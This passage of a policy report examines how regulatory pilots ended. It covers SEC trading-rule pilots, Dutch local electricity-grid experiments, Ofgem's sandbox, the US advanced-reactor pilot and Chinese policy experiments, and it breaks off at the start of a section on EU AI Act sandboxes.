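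The SEC wanted to know whether these "price tests" still served a purpose. According to Cooley's *Short Sale Pilot Program*, it sorted the stocks in the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies, by exchange, ranked each group by the value of daily trading, and took every third stock. From 2 May 2005 the price tests no longer applied to these pilot stocks, while the rest of the index served as the control. Ranking the stocks before choosing them gave both groups a similar mix of heavily and lightly traded stocks. The SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006) lists volatility, liquidity and how efficiently prices reflected information among the subjects the agency meant to study.

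Lifting the short-sale price tests did not affect volatility or other significant features of the market, according to the Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019), a consensus document by senior finance academics. Diether, Lee and Werner (2009), in *It's SHO Time! Short-Sale Price Tests and Market Quality*, found small effects. Short selling increased, and on the New York Stock Exchange intraday volatility rose slightly, as did the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices). They attributed most of this to distortions caused by the price tests themselves.

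The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) abolished the price tests for all stocks and barred exchanges from keeping their own. The financial crisis then made the repeal controversial. In 2010, the SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO* brought back a narrower restriction, which applies to a stock only after its price falls steeply. The pilot counts as scaled, but full repeal lasted only about three years. Because the pilot ran before the crisis, it provided little evidence about short selling during a crash.

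### Price bands and penny quotes

On 6 May 2010 the prices of many US shares collapsed and recovered within a very short time. The exchanges responded with a pilot that paused trading in any stock whose price moved too sharply. They then replaced the pilot with "limit up-limit down" price bands, which prohibit trades outside a set range around a stock's recent price. If the recent price is $50 and the band is 5%, trades can take place only between $47.50 and $52.50. A stock that reaches the edge of its band usually moves back within five seconds, and if it does not, trading pauses.

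The SEC approved the bands for one year on 31 May 2012 (Federal Register, 2019), and they took effect in April 2013. Because they covered the whole stock market, researchers had no control group and had to compare the results with earlier periods. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) reports that exchanges had to cancel fewer mispriced trades. It also reports that SEC economists found extreme, short-lived price swings were less common than under the earlier pauses, although this depended on the method they used. Another analysis described in the order found more pauses and cancelled trades in one of the two tiers of stocks, but it covered a period when the exchanges sometimes calculated the bands from inaccurate opening prices.

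The exchanges used the pilot to fix such faults. They corrected the opening prices, and after a turbulent day in August 2015 they changed how trading restarts after a pause. The SEC made the bands permanent in April 2019, after six extensions. The exchanges must report on them every quarter and every year.

Penny pricing for options took even longer. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. If option prices can move only in five-cent steps, a dealer cannot undercut a rival's $1.05 offer by asking $1.04. In January 2007 the SEC began a six-month pilot that let six exchanges quote options on 13 stocks and funds in one-cent steps, mainly when the option was priced below $3. It wanted to learn whether investors would benefit, and on which options most.

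The SEC kept expanding the pilot as the exchanges sent in data. By 2020 it included 363 "classes", each covering all the options on one stock, fund or index. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving Amendment No. 5 to the Plan* (2020) reports that spreads narrowed on options priced below $3 and that trading increased. Dealers offered fewer contracts at the best price, but still more than traders bought or sold. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, separately found a significant improvement in the busiest classes and no significant effect in quieter ones.

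The SEC made penny pricing permanent in April 2020, after a pilot that was planned for six months had run for more than 13 years. It received no comments on the proposal. The exchanges also made the new programme hard to change. For the first five years, any change needed the consent of every exchange, and since then it has needed the consent of two thirds of them.

Repeated extensions do not reliably predict how a pilot will end. The US patent office also kept extending its After Final Consideration Pilot, then let it expire.

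### A wider tick for small companies

The "tick" is the smallest step by which a share price can move. US exchanges cut it in 1997 and again in 2001, to one cent, and some people blamed the cuts for a decline in small companies listing on the stock market. Supporters of a wider tick hoped it would make trading small companies' shares more profitable for dealers, who would then pay for more analysts to cover those companies. In April 2012 Congress told the SEC to study the question, according to NYSE's *Tick Pilot Assessment*.

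The SEC's *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving the National Market System Plan* (2015) recounts that many panellists at a 2013 SEC discussion thought other factors mattered more to the decline in listings, though there was broad support for a pilot. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 13 to 3 against running one, Financial Advisor reported.

The SEC went ahead, and the two-year pilot began in October 2016. WatersTechnology's *Tick Size Pilot Program Launches* describes three test groups of smaller companies:

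- In one group, traders had to quote prices in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between.
- In another, they had to both quote and trade in five-cent steps, with some exceptions.
- The last group followed the same rules plus a "trade-at" requirement, which limited the ability of off-exchange venues to match the best price shown on an exchange.

Similar stocks with a one-cent tick served as the control. The wider tick did not lead more analysts to cover the companies, and it substantially raised investors' trading costs. The SEC let the pilot end without adopting the wider tick.

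The Financial Economists Roundtable thinks the SEC could have learned much of this more cheaply. A five-cent tick on a $50 share is proportionally the same as a one-cent tick on a $10 share, so researchers could have compared existing trades. It also concedes that two years may have been too short to see an effect on analysts, since it is risky for a firm to hire staff because of a rule that may soon end. This problem affects any pilot meant to encourage long-term investment.

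### The fee pilot and the appeals court

Many US exchanges pay a rebate to the trader who posts an offer and charge a fee to the trader who accepts it. Since 2005 the SEC has capped the fee at 30 cents per 100 shares. Brokers typically keep the rebates, so they have a reason to send a customer's order to the exchange that pays them most, even if the customer would do better elsewhere. Defenders say rebates encourage traders to post better prices.

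In December 2018 the SEC adopted a pilot to study the effects of exchange fees and rebates. The pilot would have lowered the fee cap to 10 cents per 100 shares for 730 stocks, banned rebates on another 730, and used all other stocks as the control. The SEC would then have measured where brokers sent their orders and how good a price customers got.

The New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and Cboe sued the SEC. The new limits would have applied to exchanges but not to the off-exchange venues that compete with them, which handled about a third of trading. The SEC suspended most of the pilot during the case, and a federal appeals court struck down the pilot in June 2020.

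The D.C. Circuit decided the case, *New York Stock Exchange LLC, et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020), on legal authority. The SEC may make rules that are necessary or appropriate to carry out the securities laws, and it argued that this power included experiments. The court replied that a general power to make rules does not authorise every particular rule. The SEC had taken no position on whether the fees were a problem and had proposed no remedy to test, but it wanted to impose real costs on some firms to find out whether there was anything to regulate. "Rules are not adopted in search of regulatory problems to solve", the court wrote. It contrasted this pilot with the tick pilot, which followed an instruction from Congress.

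The decision does not forbid all pilots. According to Sherry (2020), a concurring judge agreed that the SEC should have said more about the problem, but wrote that the agency may run experiments without specific permission from Congress. Eight months before the ruling, the Financial Economists Roundtable had recommended that regulators publish a proposed rule together with its pilot and explain which results would lead to which decision. A fee pilot designed that way would have answered much of the court's objection.

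Under the ruling, a regulator that admits it does not know the answer can weaken its authority to run a pilot to find out. In September 2024 the SEC cut the fee cap for the whole market to 10 cents per 100 shares, the level it had wanted to test, and introduced a half-cent tick for some stocks. The same court rejected a challenge to these changes in October 2025.

Neither change is in force yet. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed compliance until November 2027 because firms had too many other system changes to make. The SEC's chairman told staff to review both rules by the end of 2026, according to TradeInformer's *SEC extends NMS relief to November 2027, proposes scrapping trade-through rule* (2026). In *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, Lyudvig (2026) expects proposals to change the wider set of trading rules could come in early 2027.

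### Why three became permanent

| Pilot | Reach | Time in operation before the decision | Main result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short selling | A third of the Russell 3000 | 2 years | Little change in the market | Scaled, partly reversed in 2010 |
| Price bands | The whole stock market | 6 years | Fewer cancelled trades | Scaled |
| Penny pricing | 13 options classes, later 363 | 13 years | Narrower spreads in busy classes | Scaled |
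| Wider tick | Some smaller companies | 2 years | Higher costs, no gain in analysts | Withdrawn |
| Transaction fees | None | Never began | None | Withdrawn |

Price bands and penny pricing have no end date and have outlasted two changes of president, so both are durable regimes.

A pilot may survive because the whole market already operates under it. This explanation fits the price bands, since by 2019 every exchange had built its systems around them and ending them would have removed a protection against another crash. It fits penny pricing less well, because that pilot started small and grew as favourable data came in, so its reach was partly a result of its success. It does not fit the short-sale pilot, because most stocks were still under the old rule when the SEC abolished that rule.

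The trading pauses that came before the price bands also applied to nearly every stock, yet the exchanges replaced them after about three years. Wide coverage seems to have helped preserve the general idea of restraining runaway prices more than the original design.

Opposition from established firms at least partly explains the fate of the fee pilot, since the exchanges stood to lose business and sued the SEC. By contrast, the exchanges unanimously asked the SEC to make the price bands and penny pricing permanent. The options exchanges could amend their joint plan only by unanimous agreement, so any one of them could have blocked permanent penny pricing by that route.

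Opposition from established firms does not explain why the wider tick failed. The trade-at requirement threatened off-exchange venues, and Financial Advisor quoted a JPMorgan executive who wondered whether the requirement had become the pilot's real purpose. But the SEC could have dropped it and kept the five-cent tick, which would have raised costs mainly for investors.

The simplest explanation is that the SEC followed the results. Of the four pilots that ran, it adopted the three with acceptable results and dropped the one that made trading more expensive. This explanation is weaker for price bands and penny pricing, because the exchanges that wanted to keep them supplied much of the evidence, though SEC economists and Cornerstone Research reached broadly similar conclusions. Economists had largely expected the results of the short-sale and tick pilots, so a forecaster could have learned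 a good deal from existing research before either began.

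## Experiments in electricity rules and the US reactor pilot

The SEC could end its wider-tick pilot by letting traders quote prices in one-cent steps again. An experiment in which residents have built their own electricity grid is harder to end, because the cables are still in the ground and people still need power. Three energy schemes show the consequences. One let Dutch residents run small grids, another is a British sandbox modelled on ordinary business trials, and the third gave American reactor developers a quicker route to a first test.

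### Dutch residents as grid operators

In the Netherlands, the companies that run the electricity grid are normally separate from those that sell the power. Each region has one grid operator, and the regulator, ACM, sets its charges every year. A company needs a licence to sell electricity to households, and must show that it is reliable and financially sound. These rules protect customers, but they make it hard for homeowners on a street to share power from their solar panels.

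A decree of February 2015, Staatsblad's *Besluit experimenten decentrale duurzame elektriciteitsopwekking* (2015), let homeowners' associations and energy cooperatives apply for an exemption from parts of the Electricity Act. The government wanted to find out whether the act needed to apply in full to local renewable power. There were two kinds of project, as described by van der Waal, Das and van der Schoor (2020), in *Participatory Experimentation with Energy Law*:

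- **Project grids** could serve up to 500 users. The group built and ran the grid itself, with a single connection to the public network.
- **Large experiments** could serve up to 10,000 users. The regional operator kept the grid, and the group produced electricity and supplied it to its members.

Neither kind needed a supply licence. A group that ran its own grid could also set the charges for using it, and ACM checked only how the group had calculated them. Most exemptions lasted up to ten years.

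The government could have approved ten projects of each kind a year, or 80 over the four years it took applications, but it approved fewer than a quarter of that number. RVO's *Tussentijdse evaluatie Besluit experimenten decentrale duurzame elektriciteitsopwekking* (2025), an evaluation by the agency that granted the exemptions, counts 19, while van der Waal and colleagues count 18. The number was low because few projects applied. Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Stimulering duurzame energieproductie* (2021), a letter to parliament from the economics ministry, lists only 20 applications, of which the agency refused three.

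The approved projects were also slow to start. By June 2021, more than six years after the decree, five were running, all of them project grids. RVO found ten in operation in 2024, an eighth of the places the government had been willing to offer.

Uptake was low partly because the financial gain was small. Schoonschip, a neighbourhood in Amsterdam, linked about 30 homes to the public network through one shared connection. Its business plan estimated the yearly network charge at about €225 per home, compared with €230 for an average household. Schoonschip's homes run entirely on electricity, so they would probably have paid more than the average with individual connections. Even so, the saving was modest for the work of running a grid, and homes without their own connection also lost a yearly tax rebate.

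The decree did not change the energy tax, which in 2019 was nearly 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half the average household price of electricity. A resident who used power from a neighbour's solar panels owed the tax, because the tax authority treated each home as a separate property. Two groups disputed this and went to court. EU law also gave every resident the right to switch to an outside supplier. If enough residents switched, the group would be left with panels and batteries meant for customers it no longer had.

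Volunteers also had to do a utility company's work. At Republica Papaverweg, another Amsterdam project, the property developer spent almost all his time on the duties of an energy supplier. Elsewhere, residents had not realised they should register their private grid. The municipality connected public car chargers to it, and the residents became liable for the electricity. RVO reports that Republica and one other project want to stop.

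### The successor decree and the new energy law

The government drafted a broader decree without waiting for an evaluation of the first. The draft had no end date and no fixed limit on the number of experiments. It would have admitted grid operators and commercial suppliers, and allowed cooperatives without their own grid to supply up to 100,000 connections.

In February 2020 the Council of State (Raad van State 2020), which advises the Dutch government on draft laws, advised against adopting the decree in that form because it was neither a proper experiment nor a proper exemption. An experiment has to specify which rule it suspends, what it will try instead and how the result will be judged. An exemption sets a rule aside in a single case, on conditions that still protect what the rule was meant to protect. Under the draft, applicants would design their own trials, and the minister would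 approve each one against general criteria. If a group asked for an exemption from a security-of-supply rule, for example, nothing in the draft ensured that supply would stay equally secure.

The Council also saw a conflict with EU law. Much of Dutch electricity law implements EU directives, which each country must apply in full. The draft left the minister to check each application for conflicts with those directives, but the Council thought the decree itself should settle this in advance.

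An American court objected to similar vagueness when it struck down the SEC's fee pilot four months later. The Dutch government had some reason to be surprised, because the Council had not raised this objection to the 2015 decree or to the 2018 law on which the decree's successor was based.

The ministry could have rewritten the draft to list the permitted experiments, but it decided this would defeat the purpose, since it wanted businesses and residents to propose ideas that officials had not thought of. The cabinet dropped the decree in October 2020. The ministry's *Wijziging van de Elektriciteitswet 1998 en van de Gaswet* (2020) adds that the results would have come too late for a new Energy Act, which it then expected to take effect in early 2022. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, so new experiments would have had five years, although at the pace of the first ones many would still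 have been under construction by then.

The Energy Act provides for energy communities, whose members produce and share power. RVO expected that the large experiments could continue under it without major changes. Project grids cannot, because the act does not let a community run a grid. In *Reactie op het nadere schriftelijk overleg*, a reply to questions from the Dutch senate, the climate minister explained that people would at first be able to share electricity only if they had the same supplier (Hermans, 2025). She also saw no added value in new room for experiments, and noted that several cabinets had considered the idea without acting on it. ACM (2025) describes the narrower power that remains, which is to exempt applicants from the technical and tariff codes under the act. ACM already had this power under the old law.

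The new act's provisions on energy communities owe more to a 2019 EU directive than to the Dutch experiments. The 2021 evaluation found that the projects then running were too few and too small to show whether the rules should change. Meanwhile, parliament had made other changes by ordinary law, such as letting several wind or solar farms share one grid connection. The decree therefore counts as withdrawn. A reader who gives the experiments more credit for the new act could classify them as absorbed, but not as scaled.

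### Ofgem's sandbox in Great Britain

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, launched its sandbox in 2017. Companies could ask for temporary relief from some energy rules to try out a new product or service. Ofgem took applications in two rounds that year and received 67 expressions of interest.

Most applicants did not need a sandbox. Ofgem's *Outcome of sandbox window 1* (2018) reports that the regulator advised 22 of the 30 first-round applicants on how their business could work under the existing rules, and offered a sandbox to only three. Singapore's financial regulator had much the same experience. Ofgem's *Insights from running the regulatory sandbox* (2018) describes a smaller group that Ofgem could not help. Some wanted it to endorse their business model. Others needed a permanent rule change or more relief than it could give.

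This last group matters most for whether a sandbox leads to lasting rules, but the sandbox offered it little. Permission that expires after two years is not much use to a company whose product takes 15 years to pay for itself. The company might still run a trial to persuade the regulator to change the rule, but it would risk the rule staying the same.

In 2020 Ofgem dropped the application rounds so that companies could apply at any time, and it planned to offer relief from more of the rules in suppliers' licences, according to Current±'s *Ofgem unveils updated innovation sandbox*. The scheme is now called the Energy Regulation Sandbox, and a January consultation by Ofgem (2026) listed it among the regulator's current initiatives. Companies must evaluate their own trials, and Ofgem's *Energy Regulation Sandbox* page says the regulator will publish a summary of each trial but not the decision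 document. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what participants choose to report about their own products.

Ofgem has since tried to connect its experiments more directly to its rulebook. Its *Summary of Responses to proposal to introduce the Future Regulation Sandbox* (2024) describes a second sandbox, in which the regulator would try out a possible rule change before making it. Ofgem would start with the rule, as the FCA did in its stablecoin tests, rather than with a company's proposal for a product that a rule blocks, as in the original sandbox. The 2024 document was not a decision to go ahead, but by January 2026 the Future Regulation Sandbox was also on Ofgem's list of current initiatives.

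The Energy Regulation Sandbox counts as scaled, because a trial with two application rounds became a standing service. It also continued after the governing party changed in 2024. Whether it counts as a durable regime depends on how much use is required, and early use was low, with three offers from 30 applicants.

*Regulatory Experimentation in Energy* (2020), a working paper on similar schemes in Italy, the Netherlands and Great Britain, treats these three countries as pioneers and mentions newer programmes in France and Austria. The Dutch and British schemes were both weakly linked to permanent rules, for different reasons. In the Netherlands, nearly every applicant needed an exemption, and few built anything in time to inform the law. In Britain, most applicants could go ahead under the existing rules, so their ideas gave Ofgem no reason to change those rules.

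### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to get at least three advanced reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. A reactor is critical when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. It must be critical to generate power, but it can be critical while producing almost no heat, so a company can meet the target without generating any electricity.

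Commercial reactors in the United States normally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Reactor Pilot Program instead let developers build and test a reactor under the Department of Energy's authorisation and oversight. The department chose ten companies in August 2025. According to Nuclear News' *The progress so far* (2025), the department also promised a fast track to a later NRC licence for designs it had approved, and several companies kept the NRC informed of their work. The department does not issue those licences, so it needs the NRC's cooperation to keep that promise.

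Four reactors met the date.

| Reactor | Company | Critical | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June 2026 | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June 2026 | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June 2026 | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | By 4 July 2026 | Reactor Pilot Program |

The first three were tests at zero power. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) presents the Antares test as a basis for later reactors that could produce electricity from 2027. Valar's reactor in Utah was the first the department authorised outside a national laboratory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline*.

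On 1 July the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) declared the president's goal met, counting Deployable, which was not one of the ten companies in the pilot. American Nuclear Society's *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* noted that the letter of the order might not yet have been met, though its spirit had. Aalo, which was in the pilot, settled the matter within days. For most of that week, the answer to a forecasting question about the goal would have depended on whether it covered all reactors authorised by the department or only those in the pilot. By the stricter count, three of the ten pilot companies succeeded.

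Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the pro-nuclear advocacy group ClearPath, call the goal conservative in hindsight. It did not look conservative at the time, because nuclear projects are notorious for running late. But the department left room for failure by choosing ten companies when it needed only three to succeed. If each company independently had a 25% chance of making the date, the probability that at least three would succeed was about 47%. With only three companies, it would have been under 2%. The chances were not independent, because all ten companies needed the same department's approval. Even so, a forecaster who looked only at how often a single reactor finishes on time would have been too pessimistic.

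The department has already extended the route to developers outside the original ten by creating the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, and it announced the first four selections at the end of April 2026. Antares plans to install reactors at US military sites in 2028.

The pilot nevertheless counts as unfinished. It met its technical goal, but a lasting change in how the United States approves reactors would require companies to keep using the department's route after the deadline and the NRC to give real weight to the department's approvals. Like the two Medicare drug pilots that ended after a change of president, the programme began with an executive order, and it has not yet faced such a change.

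### What is peculiar to energy

Energy equipment lasts longer than the permission to experiment with it. The ten-year Dutch exemptions granted in 2015 and 2016 are now running out, but a neighbourhood grid can last several decades. Once its exemption ends, a group has to stop running its own grid. The regional operators told van der Waal and colleagues that they might have to take over these grids, and worried about the grids' quality and who would pay for repairs. In 2025, RVO was still asking the ministry how a group could hand over its grid. Experiments that only change a price, such as China's carbon-trading pilots, leave much less behind.

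Despite such equipment, the Energy Act still makes no provision for project grids. The draft Dutch successor would have let an exemption run for 20 years if it was unreasonable to end the project sooner. Existing businesses did protect the American radio spectrum experiment and the Canadian cryptocurrency exemptions, but ten small projects run by volunteers are easier to overrule than a mobile phone industry. The American reactors may have more protection, because the companies behind them have political support and somebody has to oversee the reactors whatever happens to the pilot.

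The network is also a monopoly, so an experimenter usually needs help from the company whose role it is taking over. Dutch groups had to explain the decree to their regional operators, sometimes to one department and then again to the operator's executives. Some operators thought even a project with 10,000 households was too small to be worth paying to help balance the grid.

Exempting only one party was often not enough. The groups running the large experiments wanted a single contract for all their members' use of the network, so that households could take turns drawing power and keep the combined peak low. Two network operators seemed interested, but the first decree had exempted only the residents, so the operators still had to follow ACM's codes, which did not provide for such a contract. By contrast, Laka, the bicycle insurer in the FCA's sandbox, needed only a regulator's permission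 and willing customers.

Finally, customers share the cost of the network, so a successful experiment can raise the bills of people who are not in it. Suppose a local network costs €230,000 a year and serves 1,000 households, which each pay €230. If 100 of them form a private grid and pay €115 each through a shared connection, they contribute €11,500 instead of €23,000. Unless the network's costs fall, the other 900 households must make up the difference by paying about €243 each.

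The Dutch operators feared that private grids would undermine cost sharing in this way. The groups could answer that they saved the operator money by reducing peak demand, which delays the need for thicker cables. Either could be right, depending on how close the local network is to capacity. The experiments were too small to measure the saving, and other customers' bills would have changed noticeably only if many more groups had joined.

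## Policy experiments in China

China's central government began more than 600 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020, on subjects from farm insurance to business licences. The Dutch government, by comparison, approved fewer than 20 electricity experiments, too few to show how often such trials change the law. Wang and Yang (2021) traced the outcomes of the Chinese experiments in *Policy Experimentation in China*, the largest count of this kind available. Slightly more than half of the finished experiments became national policy, about five times the rate for Medicare's payment pilots.

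### How an experiment becomes a national policy

The practice goes back to the 1940s, when the Communist Party had too few officials to carry out land reform everywhere at once, so it began with selected regions. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made it a standard part of economic reform in the 1980s and 1990s.

A ministry publishes general guidelines and usually chooses the participating provinces. The provinces then pick cities or counties, which write their own plans, and the ministry may add more places in later waves. If the ministry judges the trial a success, it promotes some sites as models and extends the policy nationwide. Otherwise the trial usually stops spreading. The government formally cancels few experiments, so many failures are closer to "stalled" than to "withdrawn".

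Wang and Yang searched a database of official documents for the Chinese terms for "experimentation points" and "experimental zones". They found 19,812 documents and grouped them by theme into 633 experiments. One experiment, on agricultural technology and management, includes trials of corn seed insurance, rice insurance and farmer training. Grouping trials this way may raise the success rate a little, because a broad experiment has more chances to produce a national policy.

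Wang and Yang count an experiment as rolled out if a central government document ended the trial and made the policy national. They got similar results when they instead counted policies that had reached at least two thirds of China's counties.

| Experiments counted | Number | Became national policy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 633 | 44.7% |
| Meant for the whole country | 594 | 46.0% |
| Meant for the whole country, and finished | 494 | 54.5% |
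| National timetable set in advance | 190 | 63.7% |
| No national timetable | 404 | 37.6% |

The failure rate given in the paper's text is 46.1%. This evidently excludes about 100 experiments that were still running, since counting them as failures would raise the rate to about 55%. The success rate is also 46%, but it is a share of all 594 national experiments.

The last two rows of the table are more useful to a forecaster. When a ministry has already published a timetable for national adoption, the experiment is closer to a staged launch than to a test, but more than a third of such experiments had not become national policy. Experiments without a timetable are more like real pilots, and only 38% of them had become national policy. Excluding experiments that are still running would raise that rate to at most 49%.

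The rate was 46% whether or not local governments could volunteer. It varied by subject, from 32% in agriculture to 60% in transport, although there were only 20 transport experiments.

The count also includes only trials that the central government had endorsed, so it starts late in a policy's life. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) follows policies from their first appearance. Of 94,685 policies that began with local governments, about 26% became national policy or entered a central trial. A promising scheme in a single Chinese city therefore has well under a 50% chance of becoming national policy.

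### Richer places, extra money and uncorrected results

China's planning agency says that trial sites should be "fairly representative". But in 81% of the experiments, the places that took part were richer on average than comparable places that didn't take part. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of the experiments. Sites were even less representative in experiments without a national timetable, where the government had the most to learn.

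Wang and Yang estimate that political factors such as career incentives and personal connections account for nearly half of the bias towards richer places in the choice of experiment sites. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were about 22% more likely to win promotion, while those in failed experiments gained no comparable advantage. Leaders with better promotion prospects brought more experiments to their cities. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned about 29% more experiments there.

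Local officials also tried harder during a trial. Counties spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested, and the increase was larger where leaders had more to gain. Counties that joined when the same policies went national did not raise their spending in this way.

Wang and Yang used windfalls from land sales to test whether the central government discounts trial results inflated by local circumstances. A county with flat land earns more from developers when interest rates change in their favour. The extra money can make a policy being tested there look better without improving the policy itself. Yet if a county's land revenue doubled for this reason, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The arrival of a markedly more ambitious local leader during the trial raised the chance by about 7 percentage points.

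These effects are small compared with the 54% success rate, so luck at one site rarely decides the outcome. But they would be hard to explain if the government fully corrected for local conditions. The published version of the study, Wang and Yang (2025) in the *Journal of Political Economy*, reaches the same three conclusions about site selection, extra effort and the government's failure to adjust for either.

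### Why adoption is weak evidence of success

One long experiment gave provinces direct control over county finances, bypassing the city governments between them. More than 1,100 counties joined between 2003 and 2013, and the first to join were mostly well off. The policy benefited richer counties but hurt growth in poorer ones. Wang and Yang calculate that adopting it nationally would have had no net effect. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without adopting the policy. If it had decided after the first two years, it would have seen results mostly from the richer counties that benefited.

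Other policies went national after less varied trials. For the policies that the government adopted, the estimated effect on economic growth was on average 74% smaller outside the trial sites. Any country that adopts the policies with the best trial results would see some decline, because good results are partly luck. But a drop this large means that a successful Chinese trial does little to predict how much the policy will achieve elsewhere.

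The roll-out rate therefore measures how often the government was willing to go ahead with a policy, whether or not the policy worked. The experiments may still be worth running. In The Economist's *China has a celebrated history of policy experiments* (2022), Wang calls them a "huge improvement" on making national policy with no trials, though the study did not estimate that benefit.

### Carbon trading, from seven pilots to a national market

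In a carbon market, a power station must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It can sell any allowances it doesn't need, and must buy more if it runs short. In 2011 China chose Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chongqing, Guangdong and Hubei to pilot carbon markets. All seven were among the most developed parts of the country, which fits the general pattern.

China's carbon market had only one wave of pilots before it opened nationally in July 2021. The process took ten years, while the average experiment lasted 2.25 years. A 2011 forecast that China would have a national carbon market within five years would have predicted the right policy about five years too early.

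The national market at first covered only power generation, which S&P Global put at over 2,000 companies and around 40% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. China added steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025. Officials had by then spent nearly a decade collecting emissions data from industry, according to ICAP's *China to expand national ETS to cement, steel and aluminum in 2024* (2024). Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026) reports that the market now covers 3,680 large emitters and more than 65% of national carbon dioxide emissions. The government plans to add petrochemicals and chemicals, which would raise the share to about 80%, according to Caixin's *China to Add Petrochemicals, Chemicals to National Carbon Market* (2026).

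The regional pilots kept running after the national market opened. In September 2024 they still included steel, cement and aluminium companies, which were due to move to the national market when their industries joined it. The policy now operates nationally, and the national market is gradually absorbing the pilots.

China's national carbon market has wide coverage but does not strictly limit emissions. The 2026 allocation plan still gives companies their allowances free, based on emissions per unit of output (高, 2026, *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发*). If the standard is 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a power station that generates one million megawatt-hours receives 800,000 allowances, and if it doubles its output, it receives 1.6 million. The station has a reason to become more efficient, but total emissions can still rise. Government guidance seen by S&P Global calls for an absolute cap by 2030.

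The price of an allowance averaged about 84 yuan ($12) a tonne in the first eight months of 2026, 14% more than a year earlier, according to 经济参考报's *行业扩围提速 全国碳市场迎发展新阶段* (2026).

The national carbon market has no end date and companies use it, but the leadership test for a durable regime is hard to apply. The carbon trading experiment began before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, so carbon trading has outlasted one change of national leader. The national market has operated only under Xi.

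### What carries over to other countries

In China, one party controls the trial, the evaluation, the national decision and the careers of the local officials involved. A ministry can usually make a policy national by issuing a document. It faces no risk that an election will bring opponents of the policy to power, as happened with Britain's Earnings Top-Up. A forecaster should not expect a government without these powers to adopt half of its pilots.

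Even without elections, a policy can depend on the person who started it. Luo and colleagues found that when a city's leader left office, policies begun there spread about 42% more slowly. A minister's departure reduced the number of places adopting that minister's policies by about 23%. The FDA Commissioner's voucher also depended heavily on one official, and new awards stopped when he left.

Local governments also do not always adopt national policies. Within three years, a policy that began with the central government reached, on average, only about 16 of China's 333 prefectures, the level of government below the provinces. Most central directives let local governments decide whether and when to take part. The average includes many minor policies that never went through a trial, so the figure for successful experiments may be higher.

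The biases in China's trials seem more likely than the adoption rate to apply elsewhere. Any government may prefer to test a policy where it is likely to go well, and people tend to try harder when they know others are watching. Wang and Yang cite research on American "nudge" trials, such as rewording official letters, which found that effects also shrank at larger scale. But they also cite a study that found little bias in how two research organisations chose sites for cash-transfer and small-loan experiments. Careful site selection can evidently avoid at least part of the problem.

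### Whether the old rate still holds

The number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Over the same period, the central government took more control of policy, and the share of local policies that came from the centre rose from about 30% to 42%. Before 2013, local leaders whose ideas spread widely were more likely to be promoted. That advantage then disappeared, and promotion went instead to those who quickly adopted central policies.

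This could raise or lower the adoption rate. If ministries now mostly test policies they have already settled on, more trials will end in national adoption, as they did when the ministry had set a timetable. But ministries may also have fewer good local ideas to draw on, which would lower the rate. Wang and Yang found that the rate was stable over four decades, but their data end in 2020, when many of the latest experiments presumably had no outcome yet.

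Researchers disagree about how much real experimentation continues. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann told The Economist that experimentation had become "forced and feigned" under Xi, because local officials have little room to act and fear making mistakes. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* argues that experimentation continues, based on more than 3,000 local documents and fieldwork on foreign investment policy in the cities of Foshan and Ganzhou. Officials there kept experimenting because refusing a direct order to do so was riskier than trying something that might fail. Both accounts could be right, since an official under orders to experiment may run many trials without testing anything new.

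About one in two is still a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a new central experiment will be adopted, and the estimate should be higher if the ministry has published a national timetable. Adoption is probably weaker evidence of a policy's quality than it used to be. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in their summary of *Laboratories of Autocracy*, estimate that industrial policies from the centre suit local industry 18 to 22% less well than policies local governments choose. If officials now earn promotion by adopting central policies quickly, they have less reason to report that a trial has gone badly.

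## AI sandboxes

A Chinese ministry can usually extend a trial nationwide by issuing a document, but the European Union needs 27 governments to act. Its AI Act of 2024 required every member state to have a working AI sandbox by 2 August 2026. Three months before that date, only one reportedly had one, and the EU postponed the deadline by a year. Outside the EU, Norway has made its AI sandbox permanent, while most of the British and American schemes are recent or began as proposals that needed new legislation.

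### What a firm gets under Article 57

The AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Before putting one on the market, a company must manage its risks, document how it works and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Many of these requirements are broad, and a small company may not know how to meet them.

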